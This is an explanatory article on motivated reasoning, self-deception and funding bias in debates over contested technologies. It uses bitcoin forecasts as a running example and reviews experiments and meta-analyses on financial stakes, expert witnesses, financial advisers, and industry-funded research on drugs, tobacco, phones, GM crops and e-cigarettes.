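# Bias and Motivated Reasoning in Debates over Contested Technologies

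## What is motivated reasoning, and how does it differ from lying or honest disagreement?

Motivated reasoning is reasoning in which the wish to reach a particular conclusion affects how a person seeks, weighs or remembers evidence. Psychologists have studied it in people's opinions on capital punishment, climate change, nanotechnology and caffeine. It is highly relevant to debates over contested technologies, whose benefits, harms or prospects informed people publicly dispute. Public advocates and critics of these technologies alike often have a stake, such as money, a job or a reputation, in how the technology or the debate turns out.

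Michael Saylor and Jeremy Grantham have made opposite forecasts about bitcoin, the oldest cryptocurrency. Saylor is executive chairman of Strategy, a company that sells its own stock to buy bitcoin. In early December 2025 it held 650,000 coins, worth about $58.5 billion (Fortune, 2025). At a conference in Prague, Saylor forecast a price of $700,000 and then $7 million a coin, and called this "inevitable", according to CoinGape's *Michael Saylor Shares Extremely Bullish Prediction On Bitcoin, Sets $700K Price Target* (2026). Grantham, co-founder of the asset manager GMO, has never owned any bitcoin. He told the television channel CNBC that it would go to zero "not with a bang, but a whimper", as quoted in Bitcoin Magazine's *Billionaire Investor Jeremy Grantham*. Stenlund's *Miljardär sågar bitcoins framtid* (2026) reports that Grantham made this forecast in June 2026, for the coming decades.

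Bitcoin's price has lately moved in Grantham's favor. In October 2026 Saylor announced a new bull market and predicted a price above $100,000 (Botelho, 2026, *Michael Saylor predicts bitcoin will blow past $100K*). By early December the price had crashed to $43,000 (Smith, 2026, *A requiem for Bitcoin*), and Strategy had paper losses of around $23 billion (Shubnell, 2026, *Saylor says Bitcoin remains secure against quantum threats*). But six months is too short to confirm a forecast about the coming decades, and "inevitable" sets no date, so both men can still turn out to be right.

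Several things could explain a gap between zero and seven million dollars. One of the men might be lying, or one might have made a mistake. They might have reasoned well from different views about what money is. Or what each man would like to be true may have influenced how he read the evidence. Owning no coins does not make Grantham neutral, because he has criticised bitcoin for years and a price of $700,000 would embarrass him.

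### How a wish gets into the reasoning

The standard account comes from the psychologist Ziva Kunda, whose *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) distinguishes two kinds of goal that people can bring to a question. People with an accuracy goal want the correct answer, whatever it is, while people with a directional goal want a particular answer. Both goals work by influencing which memories, beliefs and rules of inference people apply. An accuracy goal leads them to apply those that seem most appropriate, and a directional goal leads them to apply those most likely to yield the answer they want.

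Kunda argued that people draw the conclusion they want only if they can find evidence for it, because they try to build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer. She called the result an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase she borrowed from two colleagues. People have reasons for their view and have checked them, but they don't notice that they searched only part of what they know, or that if they had wanted the opposite conclusion, they might have found equally good reasons for it.

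An experiment that Kunda ran with William Klein in 1989 shows that motivation can bias a judgment but that evidence limits the bias. The subjects expected to play a history trivia game and first saw a sample of another player's performance, in which he got a perfect score. Some expected him to be their partner and others their opponent. The future partners rated him better at history than the future opponents did. Yet even the opponents judged him above average, because they had seen the perfect score. They discounted it by rating the average student as better at the game, and giving luck a larger role, than the future partners did.

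The same thing happens when people read research. In another 1989 study, by Sherman and Kunda, subjects read a detailed description of a study that linked caffeine to a serious disease. Some read that caffeine made the disease worse, and others read that it held the disease back. Heavy caffeine consumers resisted the bad news about caffeine, and light consumers resisted the good news. Those who resisted listed fewer strengths in the study and rated its methods as less sound, but they could still tell its stronger parts from its weaker ones. Their bias was a matter of degree, which makes it hard for people to notice in themselves.

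Kunda suspected that a large stake in being right might worsen motivated reasoning rather than cure it. A person who wants both accuracy and a particular answer will think harder, and harder thinking can produce better justifications for the answer already wanted. She noted that nobody had yet seriously tested this by setting the two goals against each other. Still, her suspicion is a reason to be wary of the argument that an investor with billions at risk must have thought the investment through. The investor has no doubt thought hard about it, but possibly only to justify a conclusion they already wanted.

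### Lying, error and honest disagreement

A liar says what he believes to be false so that others will believe it. Because this definition depends entirely on the speaker's belief, a lie can happen to be true, and a false statement that profits the speaker is not a lie if he believes it. A motivated reasoner believes what he says, so he tends to act in private as he speaks in public. A liar may not, and a promoter who urges others to buy while quietly selling reveals that he does not believe his own advice.

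Strategy's bitcoin holdings are therefore evidence against lying, but they are also the best reason to suspect motivated reasoning. The company has put tens of billions of dollars into bitcoin and kept buying, as a believer would. It could still be insincere, because a holder of that size who came to have doubts could hardly say so, or sell, without driving the price down. A speaker can also fall between the liar and the sincere believer by saying only true things and choosing the ones that help their case, which may mislead an audience badly.

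Ordinary errors don't favor a particular conclusion. People misjudge probabilities even on questions where they have nothing to gain, and rewarding them for accuracy does not always help. In one well-known puzzle, a witness says that the car in a hit-and-run accident was green. Subjects learn how reliable the witness is and how common green cars are, and they typically make the mistake of ignoring the second figure. Ginossar and Trope, in a 1987 study that Kunda describes, asked some subjects to answer as though they were the lawyer for the green car company. These subjects did use the neglected figure, and when green cars were rare they gave much lower estimates that the car was green. Wanting a particular conclusion had led them to the better method. Kunda cautions that the lawyers may just have thought harder, since the study could not show whether they would have ignored the figure had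 it hurt their client. Still, one cannot detect motivated reasoning by looking for bad arguments, because the argument may be excellent and the bias may lie in when the speaker chooses to use it.

Honest disagreement is harder to distinguish from motivated reasoning than lying is, because people can respond correctly to the same evidence and still disagree. A prior belief is how probable a person thinks a claim is before seeing new evidence. Updating is changing that probability to fit the evidence, and the change should be larger when the evidence more strongly favours one answer over the other. Suppose one investor thinks it 80 per cent likely that bitcoin will be worth more in ten years, and another thinks it 10 per cent likely. The price then crashes, and both agree that such a crash is twice as likely if bitcoin will not be worth more in ten years as if it will. Correct updating takes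 the optimist to about 67 per cent and the pessimist to about 5. They still disagree strongly, but neither was biased in how they handled the crash.

Prior beliefs may also justify some unequal treatment of evidence, though scholars disagree, as Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) explain in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, a review of open questions in the field. Some hold that if a person reached a view through experience and argument, it is rational to expect more flaws in findings against it and to look harder for them, as physicists do with perpetual-motion machines. Others reply that a prior belief is only as reliable as the way the person formed it, and that people choose which sources to trust. Under the rival standard, readers should judge a study's quality without regard to whether they welcome its result. Hutmacher and colleagues point out that experiments cannot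 settle which standard is right, because the question is what people ought to do. The objection to relying on prior beliefs does seem stronger in debates over technologies, since someone whose confidence in a cryptocurrency comes mostly from other holders has a prior belief that deserves little deference.

### Four ways a stake and an opinion come to go together

People who hold a cryptocurrency tend to be more hopeful about it than other people. Presumably, engineers are also more hopeful about the systems they build, and campaigners are less hopeful about the things they campaign against. Four different explanations could account for this pattern.

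| Explanation | A holder who forecasts a rise | A non-holder who forecasts a collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Selection effect: the belief led to the stake | Bought because she expected a rise | Stayed out because he expected a collapse |
| Influence: the stake changed the belief | Grew more hopeful after buying | Grew more scornful after passing up the chance to buy |
| Insincerity: the speaker says what pays | Talks the price up in order to sell | Talks it down to sell a rival investment |
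| Common cause: something else led to both | Distrusts central banks, and so buys and expects a rise | Trusts central banks, and so does neither |

A selection effect is a pattern that arises from who chooses to hold, work on or speak about a technology, without any change in their beliefs. It affects who speaks as well as who buys. A bitcoin conference is unlikely to give its keynote to a holder who thinks bitcoin might do reasonably well, and a television producer has little use for a sceptic who thinks it is probably overpriced. A public debate can therefore look highly polarised even if no one in it has distorted their judgment.

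These explanations can also apply to the same person, who may buy something because he believes in it and then grow more certain because he owns it. Ownership can also influence people's views without biasing them, since owners may read more about what they own and learn things that others do not know.

A correlation can't distinguish these four explanations, because all of them predict it. If a survey finds that cryptocurrency owners expect higher returns than non-owners, the belief may have come first, the stake may have come first, the owners may be talking up their holdings, or politics may lie behind both. Asking about timing helps only a little, and few speakers leave as much of a record as Noah Smith, the economics writer whose requiem gave the December price. Smith had owned bitcoin since 2017 and sold a few days before he published the piece. By his own account, he had meant to sell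 a couple of months earlier to buy AI stocks, and forgot, so the timing is weak evidence that selling freed him to be gloomy.

Older research on smoking had the same problem. In 1965 Kassarjian and Cohen found that smokers were less persuaded than non-smokers by the US Surgeon General's report on the dangers of smoking. Kunda objected that this might not be wishful thinking, since smokers may have thought smoking less dangerous before they saw the report. She tried to avoid the problem by using an article that described caffeine as risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine doubted the article more than women who consumed little. Among men, who presumably held the same prior beliefs about caffeine but had nothing to fear from the article, consumption made no difference. The gap among women also disappeared when the article called the risk mild. This is much better evidence, though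 the women chose how much caffeine they consumed, so heavy and light consumers may have differed in other ways.

Random assignment removes people's choice of whether to hold a stake. Suppose a researcher tosses a coin for each of a thousand people and gives bitcoin to those who get heads. Their beliefs cannot have led them to own it, and politics, temperament and prior beliefs will be spread about evenly across the two groups. If the new owners are more hopeful about bitcoin than the others a month later, the stake caused the difference. The trivia game is strong evidence for the same reason: Klein and Kunda assigned people to be partner or opponent at random, so the two groups had no reason to differ in what they already believed about the player. Random assignment leaves one ambiguity, since the new owners may have changed their minds or only their answers. To separate the two, researchers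 need another method, such as paying people for accurate forecasts. Researchers also cannot randomly assign the stakes that matter most, such as the $58 billion in Saylor's case, so an experiment can show that stakes change beliefs in general but not that Saylor's changed his.

### What psychologists still dispute

Thirty-five years after Kunda's paper, Hutmacher and colleagues regard the basic effect as robust because researchers have reproduced it with many topics, designs and measures. What triggers the effect, how it works, and how to recognise a case of it remain open questions.

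Recognition is the most difficult of these, for the same reason as in the smoking example. What people want to be true is usually also what they already believe, so motivated reasoning and sincere prior belief predict the same behaviour. In *Heart over mind*, Trucharte and colleagues (2025) showed 891 Spanish voters cases in which a politician's actions seemed to contradict his words, and asked them to rate the contradiction from 1 to 10. Left-wing participants saw more contradiction in right-wing politicians, and right-wing participants saw more in left-wing ones. Loyalty would explain this, but so would a sincere belief, formed over years, that the other side's politicians are hypocrites. Researchers can't separate the two explanations by assigning people to political sides at random.

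The best recent attempt to separate the effects of belief and desire is a 2024 experiment by Celniker and Ditto, which the review describes. They asked participants separately whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it. Participants then judged the methods of a fictitious study of the policy, with only some knowing its results. Both belief and desire biased the judgments. A sceptic can still object that people believe a policy works because they like it, or like it because they believe it works, and measuring the two separately does not remove that influence.

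The evidence for bias is strongest in how people evaluate information once they have it. Selective memory seems to matter less. A meta-analysis found that people remember information they agree with only slightly better, with large differences between studies. People generally prefer to read what agrees with them, but some seek out the other side in order to rebut it, so both reading and avoiding an opponent can be signs of the same motive. Researchers disagree about whether people who want a particular conclusion reason differently or merely stop sooner when they like the answer. They also disagree about whether people really update more on good news than on bad, which some critics attribute to a statistical artefact. There is no agreement on whether intelligence reduces bias. Some studies find less bias among people with stronger scientific reasoning, while others find that able people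 use their ability to defend what they already think. The second possibility is worrying here because many advocates and critics of any technology are intelligent.

Kunda argued that any wish about the outcome, including a wish for money, can set off motivated reasoning. Others argue that such wishes bias people only to the extent that they involve the self. On that view, a coffee drinker resists bad news about coffee more because he sees himself as a coffee drinker than because he would miss the taste. Some laboratory results count against this view, because people favour welcome outcomes even in abstract learning tasks unrelated to who they are. It is unclear, though, whether the same mechanism is at work in those tasks.

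Three sources of bias are central to disputes over contested technologies: money, prior commitment and group identity. Money is the most obvious. Prior commitment to a position that would be damaging or embarrassing to give up can bias people with no financial stake, as it may bias Grantham. Group identity can bias people who have neither invested nor spoken publicly, because they belong to a company, movement or political side that has a view. All three push Saylor in the same direction, so his case cannot show how much each contributes.

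## Does having money at stake change what people believe, or only what they say?

Money is the easiest of these three sources of bias to test, because an experimenter can assign stakes at random and pay people for accurate answers given in private. People then have little reason to report something they don't believe, since doing so would lose them money and persuade nobody. These experiments show that a stake can change beliefs, though usually by a modest amount and less reliably than common sense suggests.

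### Farmers and bakers

In one of the simplest designs, described in *Wishful Thinking* (2011), the economist Guy Mayraz showed 145 Oxford students charts of what he told them were wheat prices. Each chart stopped before day 100, and the students forecast that day's price. About half of them played farmers, who had grown their wheat for £4,000 and would sell it at the day-100 price. The others played bakers, who would have to buy wheat at that price to fill a £16,000 bread order. The price always lay between £4,000 and £16,000, so farmers hoped for a high price and bakers for a low one. For one chart, picked at random, Mayraz paid each student £1 for every £1,000 of profit, plus a bonus of up to £1 for accuracy. The bonus formula on average paid most to students who reported what they believed. The forecasts had no effect on the price.

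The farmers' forecasts were on average £452 higher than the bakers'. If the roles made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about twice in 10,000 experiments. The gap was less than 4 per cent of the £12,000 range, but the students had only a few pounds at stake and had played their roles for less than an hour.

Mayraz had reason to think he was underestimating the gap, because a cautious farmer might forecast a lower price than she expects so that she at least collects the bonus if wheat sells badly. He excluded thirteen students who admitted afterwards that they had not always given their best guess. With them included, the gap is £390. However, he assigned roles to whole sessions, six of farmers and six of bakers, while his statistics treat the students in a session as independent of one another. If sessions differed for reasons other than the role, chance could produce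 such a gap more often than he calculated.

Mayraz also wanted to know whether people weigh what a biased belief will cost them. In a theory that the economists Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker proposed in 2005, people enjoy looking forward to good things, so they let themselves expect more than the evidence supports. They stop at the point where the extra pleasure no longer makes up for the worse decisions. If a farmer raises the price he expects by an amount *b*, his pleasure grows in proportion to *b*, but the bonus money he can expect to lose grows in proportion to *b*². The best compromise is

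*b* = *w* × *κσ*² / *α*

where *κ* is the money he gains for each pound on the price, *σ*² measures how uncertain he is about the price, *α* is the size of the accuracy bonus, and *w* depends on how much he values pleasant expectations compared with real money. In Mayraz's own theory, people do no such weighing. Their wishes simply tilt the probabilities, so that a price seems more likely the more they would gain from it. The bias is then

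*b* = *ψ* × *κσ*²

where *ψ* measures how optimistic the person is. Both theories predict that the bias grows with the stake and with uncertainty. Only Brunnermeier and Parker's predicts that it shrinks when accuracy pays better.

Mayraz tested whether higher stakes reduce the bias by raising the maximum bonus from £1 to £5 in some sessions. Brunnermeier and Parker's formula predicts that the gap should fall to a fifth, from £298 to about £60, but in those sessions it was £645. The estimates are rough, with standard errors of £164 and £210, so the rise may well be chance, and the higher bonus could even have reduced the bias a little. But a fall to a fifth is very hard to reconcile with the results.

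As both theories predict, Mayraz found a larger gap when students were less certain. It was £635 on the charts where they were less confident and £269 on those where they were more confident. When the evidence nearly settles a question, wanting a different answer makes little difference. The more confident students also showed a larger gap than the less confident ones, £628 against £276, though that difference is only weakly significant. This is some evidence against the possibility that students who thought the task impossible just wrote down the price they would like, because the least confident students would then have shown the largest gap.

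### Hoping for gains and fearing losses

Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez, in *Farmers and Bakers*, failed to reproduce Mayraz's result and found apparent pessimism instead, according to Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*. Other experiments in which people could win money gave mixed results. Engelmann and colleagues noted that nearly all the laboratory studies concerned gains, while the evidence from ordinary life mostly concerns things people dread. People at risk of Huntington's disease, for example, tend to be optimistic about their health and reluctant to be tested.

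They therefore ran five experiments with 1,714 participants in total, four of them entirely about bad outcomes. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to fit a hypothesis to the results. In the first experiment, 60 people in Amsterdam saw a striped pattern for 150 milliseconds and had to decide whether it tilted left or right. One direction of tilt meant a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock within the next eight seconds. Participants were paid for accuracy and their answers did not affect the shock, so anyone who wanted the payment should have reported the tilt as well as they could. They correctly identified 72 per cent of the harmless patterns but only 69 per cent of the patterns that threatened a shock. Their stated confidence, collected under a payment rule that rewarded honesty, showed the same bias.

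Later experiments replaced the shock with money and varied the task. The last column shows how much more accurate, in percentage points, participants were when the truth was welcome than when it was unwelcome.

| Participants | What was at stake | What they judged | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | An electric shock | Tilt of one pattern | 4 |
| 221 | Losing 10p or £5 | Tilt of one pattern | 17 |
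| 426 | Losing £1 | Overall tilt of eight patterns | 4 |
| 407 | Losing £1 | Whether red or blue dots were in the majority | 8 |
| 300 | Losing 50p | Tilt of one pattern | 14 |
| 300 | Gaining 50p | Tilt of one pattern | −5 |

The 600 people in the last two rows could all earn the same range of amounts. Half began with £16 and lost 50p whenever a particular pattern appeared, and the other half began with nothing and gained 50p whenever a particular pattern appeared. Those who could lose money showed wishful thinking, while those who could gain it were slightly worse at recognising the pattern that paid them. Some of the second group may have been hedging, like Mayraz's cautious farmers, since participants who described themselves as risk-seeking showed little of this pessimism.

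If the same holds outside the laboratory, an investor who has borrowed to buy a cryptocurrency and is watching its price fall would be more prone to wishful thinking than one who has bought a little and hopes to get rich. A worker afraid of losing her job to a machine would be inclined to believe that the machine does not work, which is not the bias people usually suspect in critics of a technology. But seeing a pattern flashed on a screen is very different from fearing for a career, and Engelmann and colleagues warn that the size of the effect depends heavily on context.

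The researchers also tested whether a larger bonus for accuracy would help, with the high bonus up to 200 times the low one. Participants took longer over their answers when the bonus was high and reported concentrating harder. In the first three experiments, the high bonus made them neither more accurate nor less biased. In an earlier study, two members of the team had found that paying debaters for accuracy did not reduce their self-persuasion. The dot task was different because participants could take their time and count the dots. Among those who sometimes counted, the high bonus reduced the bias. The 36 people who always counted were right 88 per cent of the time and showed no significant bias, though they may have been more careful to begin with.

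These results partly answer a question Kunda left open, which is what happens when people strongly want to be right but also strongly want a particular answer. Wanting to be right seems to help when it leads people to gather better evidence, and to do little when there is no better evidence to gather. Nobody can yet gather evidence that would settle bitcoin's price in 2045, so having billions at stake may not make an investor's forecast less biased.

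It is less clear whether a bigger stake produces a bigger bias. When Mayraz halved the stake, the gap roughly halved, from £495 to £260, but he had too few students to rule out that the stake made no difference. When Engelmann and colleagues raised the possible loss from 10p to £5, participants reported more anxiety, but the increase in their bias was too small to distinguish from chance. So one cannot scale these results up to estimate the bias of someone who holds billions of dollars of bitcoin.

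### Owners and the news about what they own

Unlike Mayraz's farmers, real owners keep receiving news about what they own. In *Ownership, Learning, and Beliefs*, Hartzmark, Hirshman and Imas (2021) found that ownership changes how people respond to this news. In the main experiment, described in a 2019 draft, online participants bought shares in three of six imaginary goods and then watched the prices of all six for 15 rounds. Each good had its own fixed chance of rising in any round. Every round, participants estimated that chance for each good, whether or not they owned it, and could win a $1 bonus for an accurate estimate. The goods were identical at the start, so the choice of which to buy was effectively random. The results were similar when the researchers assigned the goods.

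The correct estimate depends only on how often the price has risen and fallen. Someone who begins by thinking every possible chance equally likely, and then sees *u* rises and *d* falls, should estimate the chance of a rise as

(*u* + 1) / (*u* + *d* + 2)

After six rises and three falls this is 7/11, or about 64 per cent. The order of the rises and falls makes no difference, and neither does owning the good.

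Participants came close to this standard for goods they did not own, but for goods they owned, they gave too much weight to the most recent price changes. Owners were more optimistic than non-owners after good news and more pessimistic after bad news. Wishful thinking cannot explain this, because it would have made owners more optimistic in both cases. Hartzmark and colleagues attribute it to attention. When they asked participants only about the goods they did not own, which drew their attention to those goods, participants overreacted to news about them in much the same way.

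News also changed the prices that people named. Owners typically ask more for a thing than other people will pay for it, a gap economists call the endowment effect. In an experiment with portable battery chargers, the gap grew substantially after people saw good Amazon ratings and disappeared after they saw bad ones. In a survey of American consumers, the researchers also found that shareholders' forecasts followed past stock-market returns about twice as strongly as other people's. That evidence is weaker because the shareholders had chosen to own shares.

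If holders of a cryptocurrency behave like these owners, they will be too enthusiastic in a boom and too gloomy in a crash. A disillusioned holder is therefore not necessarily a better guide than an enthusiastic one, since both may be overreacting to the latest price. Holders who stay just as optimistic through a crash probably have some other reason for their optimism, such as a public position to defend.

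Achtypi, Ashby and colleagues (2020), however, found in *The Endowment Effect and Beliefs About the Market* that ownership did not change beliefs. They suspected that the endowment effect arises because buyers want a bargain and sellers want a fair price. They first combined 13 earlier studies in which buyers and sellers had both seen the store price of a product. Both groups named prices below the store's, but sellers came closer to it. These studies measured the prices people named, not their beliefs, so Achtypi and colleagues measured beliefs in three experiments.

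Two experiments found that owning an item changed the price people named for it but not their beliefs about prices or quality. In one, researchers gave some student volunteers a university water bottle, which cost £6.99 in the campus shop, and gave others £4 instead. Owners typically wanted £4 to part with the bottle, while non-owners would typically pay £1. Both groups then estimated the range of prices for water bottles across the whole market, with prizes for the best estimates. The two groups' estimates hardly differed. The data were about four and a half times as probable if ownership made no difference to the estimates as if it did, which is moderate evidence from only 76 people. In the other experiment, owners and non-owners agreed about an item's quality and about what an item of that quality should cost, but sellers asked for roughly that amount and buyers offered much less.

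These findings are probably compatible with the others. The owners of the water bottles received no news about them, and news made owners and non-owners diverge in the experiments by Hartzmark and colleagues. Most people also know roughly what a water bottle costs, and Mayraz found less bias where there was less uncertainty. The owners also had little to be anxious about, since they would lose almost nothing if they discovered that water bottles are cheap. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these differences matters most. But people who own a cryptocurrency receive news about it constantly, cannot know its future value and may have a lot to lose, so the water bottle findings give little reason to think their beliefs are unbiased.

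### Learning who pays before looking at the evidence

Advisers and expert witnesses earn money by giving opinions, so they have a reason both to lie and to deceive themselves. Uri Gneezy, Silvia Saccardo and colleagues (2020) separated lying from self-deception in *Bribing the Self* by varying when participants learned about a commission. The participants recommended one of two investments to a client and earned the commission if they recommended a particular one. Some learned about the commission before they examined the investments, and others learned about it afterwards but before they made their recommendation.

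All the advisers knew about the commission by the time they gave advice, so any of them could have lied to earn it. Yet those who knew about it before they evaluated the two investments were more likely to recommend the one that paid them. They could evaluate the investments while hoping that the one with the commission was better, and could come to believe that it was. Those who learned about the commission after judging that investment to be worse could earn it only by knowingly giving bad advice, and fewer were willing to. The difference in how often the two groups recommended that investment therefore measures self-deception.

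Mayraz describes an experiment by George Loewenstein, Linda Babcock and colleagues in which people played the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit and could earn money by predicting what the judge would award. The plaintiffs still predicted higher awards than the defendants, and this led to costly failures to settle. One explanation is that people remembered the arguments for their own side best because they had read the case with that side in mind. Babcock and colleagues supported this explanation in 1995, when they found that the two sides disagreed much less if they learned their roles only after reading the case.

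Professional training does not prevent this kind of bias. Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders from their case files. They led some to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. The experts scored each offender on two standard risk-assessment instruments. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations, so the average prosecution expert gave a higher score than about 80 per cent of the defence experts.

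The effect was stronger on a checklist of psychopathic traits, which takes a lot of judgment, than on an instrument that mostly records facts such as age and previous convictions. That fits Mayraz's finding about uncertainty. The experiment cannot show whether the experts believed their own scores, because Murrie and colleagues did not pay them for accuracy. It also cannot show whether they hoped for more work from the same side or simply felt loyal to it.

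### Sincere advisers with poor portfolios

Outside the laboratory, researchers can check whether people follow their own advice. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2016) uses records from three Canadian firms that sold mutual funds. The records cover 565,780 clients between 1999 and 2013 and include the personal portfolios of 4,733 advisers. The advisers earned commissions on the funds they sold, and critics suspect that advisers recommend expensive funds to earn these commissions. An adviser who did this knowingly would presumably buy cheaper funds for himself.

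The advisers invested their own money much as their clients did. Clients put 1.4 per cent of their money into passive funds, which follow a market index at low cost, and advisers put in 1.1 per cent. Both groups tended to buy funds that had recently done well. After fees and an adjustment for risk, both trailed the market by 2 to 3 per cent a year. Advisers also received commissions on their own purchases, but even counting these, their returns were within about a fifth of a percentage point of their clients'.

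To test whether advisers held expensive funds only to convince their clients, Linnainmaa and colleagues followed advisers who had left the industry. These former advisers kept buying expensive, actively managed funds and chasing recent winners. The average adviser would have earned more by copying his clients' portfolios exactly. Previtero, a coauthor, received funding from Canadian financial firms for the research, and the industry would presumably rather hear that its advisers are mistaken than that they are dishonest. Still, it is hard to explain why a dishonest adviser would keep buying bad funds for himself after he had stopped selling them.

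The Canadian advisers' sincerity did not protect their clients. When an adviser died, retired or resigned, the clients who moved to a new adviser began to trade in the new adviser's style. When Linnainmaa and colleagues ranked advisers by the performance of their personal portfolios, clients of the worst tenth earned returns 1.2 per cent lower than clients of the best tenth. A promoter's own holdings are evidence that he believes his forecasts, but sincere advice can still be poor, as it was from some of the Canadian advisers. Investors often treat such holdings as a reason to trust the forecasts, as Saylor's admirers may do with Strategy's bitcoin.

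The records do not show where the advisers' beliefs came from. Linnainmaa and colleagues suggest that people who believe skilled managers can beat the market are more likely to become advisers. Years of earning commissions may also have strengthened this belief, in which case it persisted after the commissions stopped. In either case, they argue, removing conflicts of interest may lower the cost of advice by less than policymakers hope, because advisers would keep recommending the funds they believe in.

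## Do studies of a technology depend on who paid for them?

People who argue about a technology usually cite studies, and companies pay for many of those studies. Experiments with commissions and hired experts show that money can bias one person's judgment. A study involves many judgments about what to test, how to test it and what to publish, so a funder has many more chances to affect the result. Studies paid for by a product's maker tend to favour the product, both in medicine and in several contested technologies, but the reason is much harder to establish.

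### Drugs and medical devices

Researchers have examined this question most thoroughly in medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Lundh and colleagues for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, includes 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

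Lundh and colleagues found that sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the product worked. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this risk ratio (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) was 1.17 to 1.37. So if 50 of every 100 other studies favoured a product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. For overall conclusions, the ratio was 1.34. Only four papers had usable data on harms, too few to show a difference in either direction.

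The sponsored studies looked no worse on the standard checks. Lundh and colleagues found no difference in how well researchers had randomised patients, followed them up or avoided selective reporting. Sponsored studies more often had satisfactory blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who receives which treatment. However, the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their results less often (a ratio of 0.83). Lundh and colleagues inferred that there is an industry bias that the standard checks cannot detect. They also wrote that sponsorship "leads to" favourable results, but their comparison cannot prove this because nobody assigned the sponsors at random.

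### Passive smoking

After the US Environmental Protection Agency reported on secondhand smoke in 1992, a Swiss subsidiary of Philip Morris looked for "independent" consultants to publish on the subject. The first resulting article was a literature review on smoking and sudden infant death. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* compared two drafts of that review with the published version, examined the comments that Philip Morris executives had made on the first draft, and found that the conclusions changed before publication.

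The 16 Cities Study compared people's exposure to smoke at work and at home. The tobacco company R.J. Reynolds took a large part in designing and running the study and never clearly disclosed this, according to *The Tobacco Industry’s Role in the 16 Cities Study*. The researchers pooled data from workplaces that restricted smoking and workplaces that did not. The industry could then cite the study as evidence that people breathed in little smoke at work compared with home, and use it to oppose restrictions. Presented differently, the same data show substantial exposure at work. This case shows how a sponsor can affect research, but not how often it happens.

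### Mobile phone radiation

Huss, Egger and colleagues (2006), in *Source of Funding and Results of Studies of Health Effects*, reviewed 59 experiments in which researchers exposed volunteers to the kind of radiation phones emit and measured outcomes such as brain activity, hormones and memory. The phone industry alone paid for 12, and public agencies or charities paid for 11. The others had mixed funding or named no funder. Four of the 12 industry studies had at least one statistically significant effect, compared with nine of the 11 funded by public agencies or charities. The odds of an effect were therefore 4 to 8 and 9 to 2 respectively, and dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 0.11. The confidence interval, 0.02 to 0.78, is wide because there were so few studies.

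The industry studies measured more outcomes, typically 17 or 18 against 10. That should have produced more false alarms. If the radiation did nothing and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one significant result among *n* outcomes would be

1 − 0.95ⁿ

which is 40 per cent for 10 outcomes and about 59 per cent for 17 or 18. Outcomes within a study are usually related, which lowers both figures, so the industry's 33 per cent is not suspicious in itself. The public studies' 82 per cent needs explaining just as much. It could reflect a real effect, poor experiments or a preference for publishing positive findings.

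*Source of funding in experimental studies of mobile phone use on health* (van Nierop, Röösli and colleagues, 2010) added 75 newer experiments to the team's review from four years earlier. The share of studies reporting an effect in the abstract had fallen from 63 to 36 per cent, and it fell whoever paid. The team suspected that better equipment explained the fall. In older experiments, participants may have felt heat or heard a sound when the phone was on, which would have told them when to expect an effect. Industry-funded studies were still less likely to report an effect, with an odds ratio of 0.20 after adjustment for year of publication. Studies with no stated funder were the most likely to report one, and in the earlier review they were also the worst designed.

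The evidence moved towards the answer that phone companies wanted, probably in part because the experiments got better. Someone who had dismissed every industry study in 2005 would probably have overestimated the effects.

### Genetically modified crops

Bt crops carry genes from a bacterium that make them toxic to certain insects. In *Conflicts of Interest in GM Bt Crop Efficacy and Durability Studies*, Guillemaud, Lombaert and Bourguet (2016) classified 672 papers on whether these crops control pests (efficacy) and whether pests will become resistant (durability). They judged each paper's conclusion without knowing who had written or funded it. They recorded a tie to a GM crop company if one employed an author or paid for some of the work, and they could determine this for 579 papers. The table shows the share of papers whose conclusions favored the companies.

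| Topic | Papers with an industry tie | Papers without |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 81 of 117 (69%) | 57 of 105 (54%) |
| Durability | 42 of 112 (38%) | 69 of 245 (28%) |
| Both | 123 of 229 (54%) | 126 of 350 (36%) |

The overall gap is 18 percentage points, but part of it comes from the choice of topic. Efficacy papers tend to be good news for companies whoever writes them, and they made up 51 per cent of the papers with ties but only 30 per cent of the others. Within each topic the gap is smaller, 15 points for efficacy and 9 for durability. Weighting these by the mix of topics in the tied papers gives

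0.51 × 15 + 0.49 × 9 ≈ 12 points

so about two-thirds of the gap remains when the topic is the same. It also remained when Guillemaud and colleagues allowed for differences between the leading authors, which counts against the idea that companies simply work with optimistic scientists.

Diels, Cunha and colleagues examined 94 papers on the safety and nutritional value of GM food in *Association of financial or professional conflict of interest to research outcomes*. All 41 papers with an author employed by industry favoured the product, compared with 39 of the other 53. Declared funding made no detectable difference, but only six papers declared industry funding that created a conflict of interest, and about half named no funder. Diels and colleagues suggest that companies may join only research likely to go well for them.

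### E-cigarettes

The largest differences are in research on e-cigarettes. *A conflict of interest is strongly associated with tobacco industry-favourable results* (2019) covers 94 laboratory studies, whose abstracts two assessors read without knowing who had written them. Authors with no financial tie found potentially harmful effects or substances in 95.1 per cent of their studies, compared with 39.4 per cent for authors with a tie and 7.7 per cent for authors with ties to tobacco companies. The odds ratio for finding no harm was 91.5 for strong or moderate ties.

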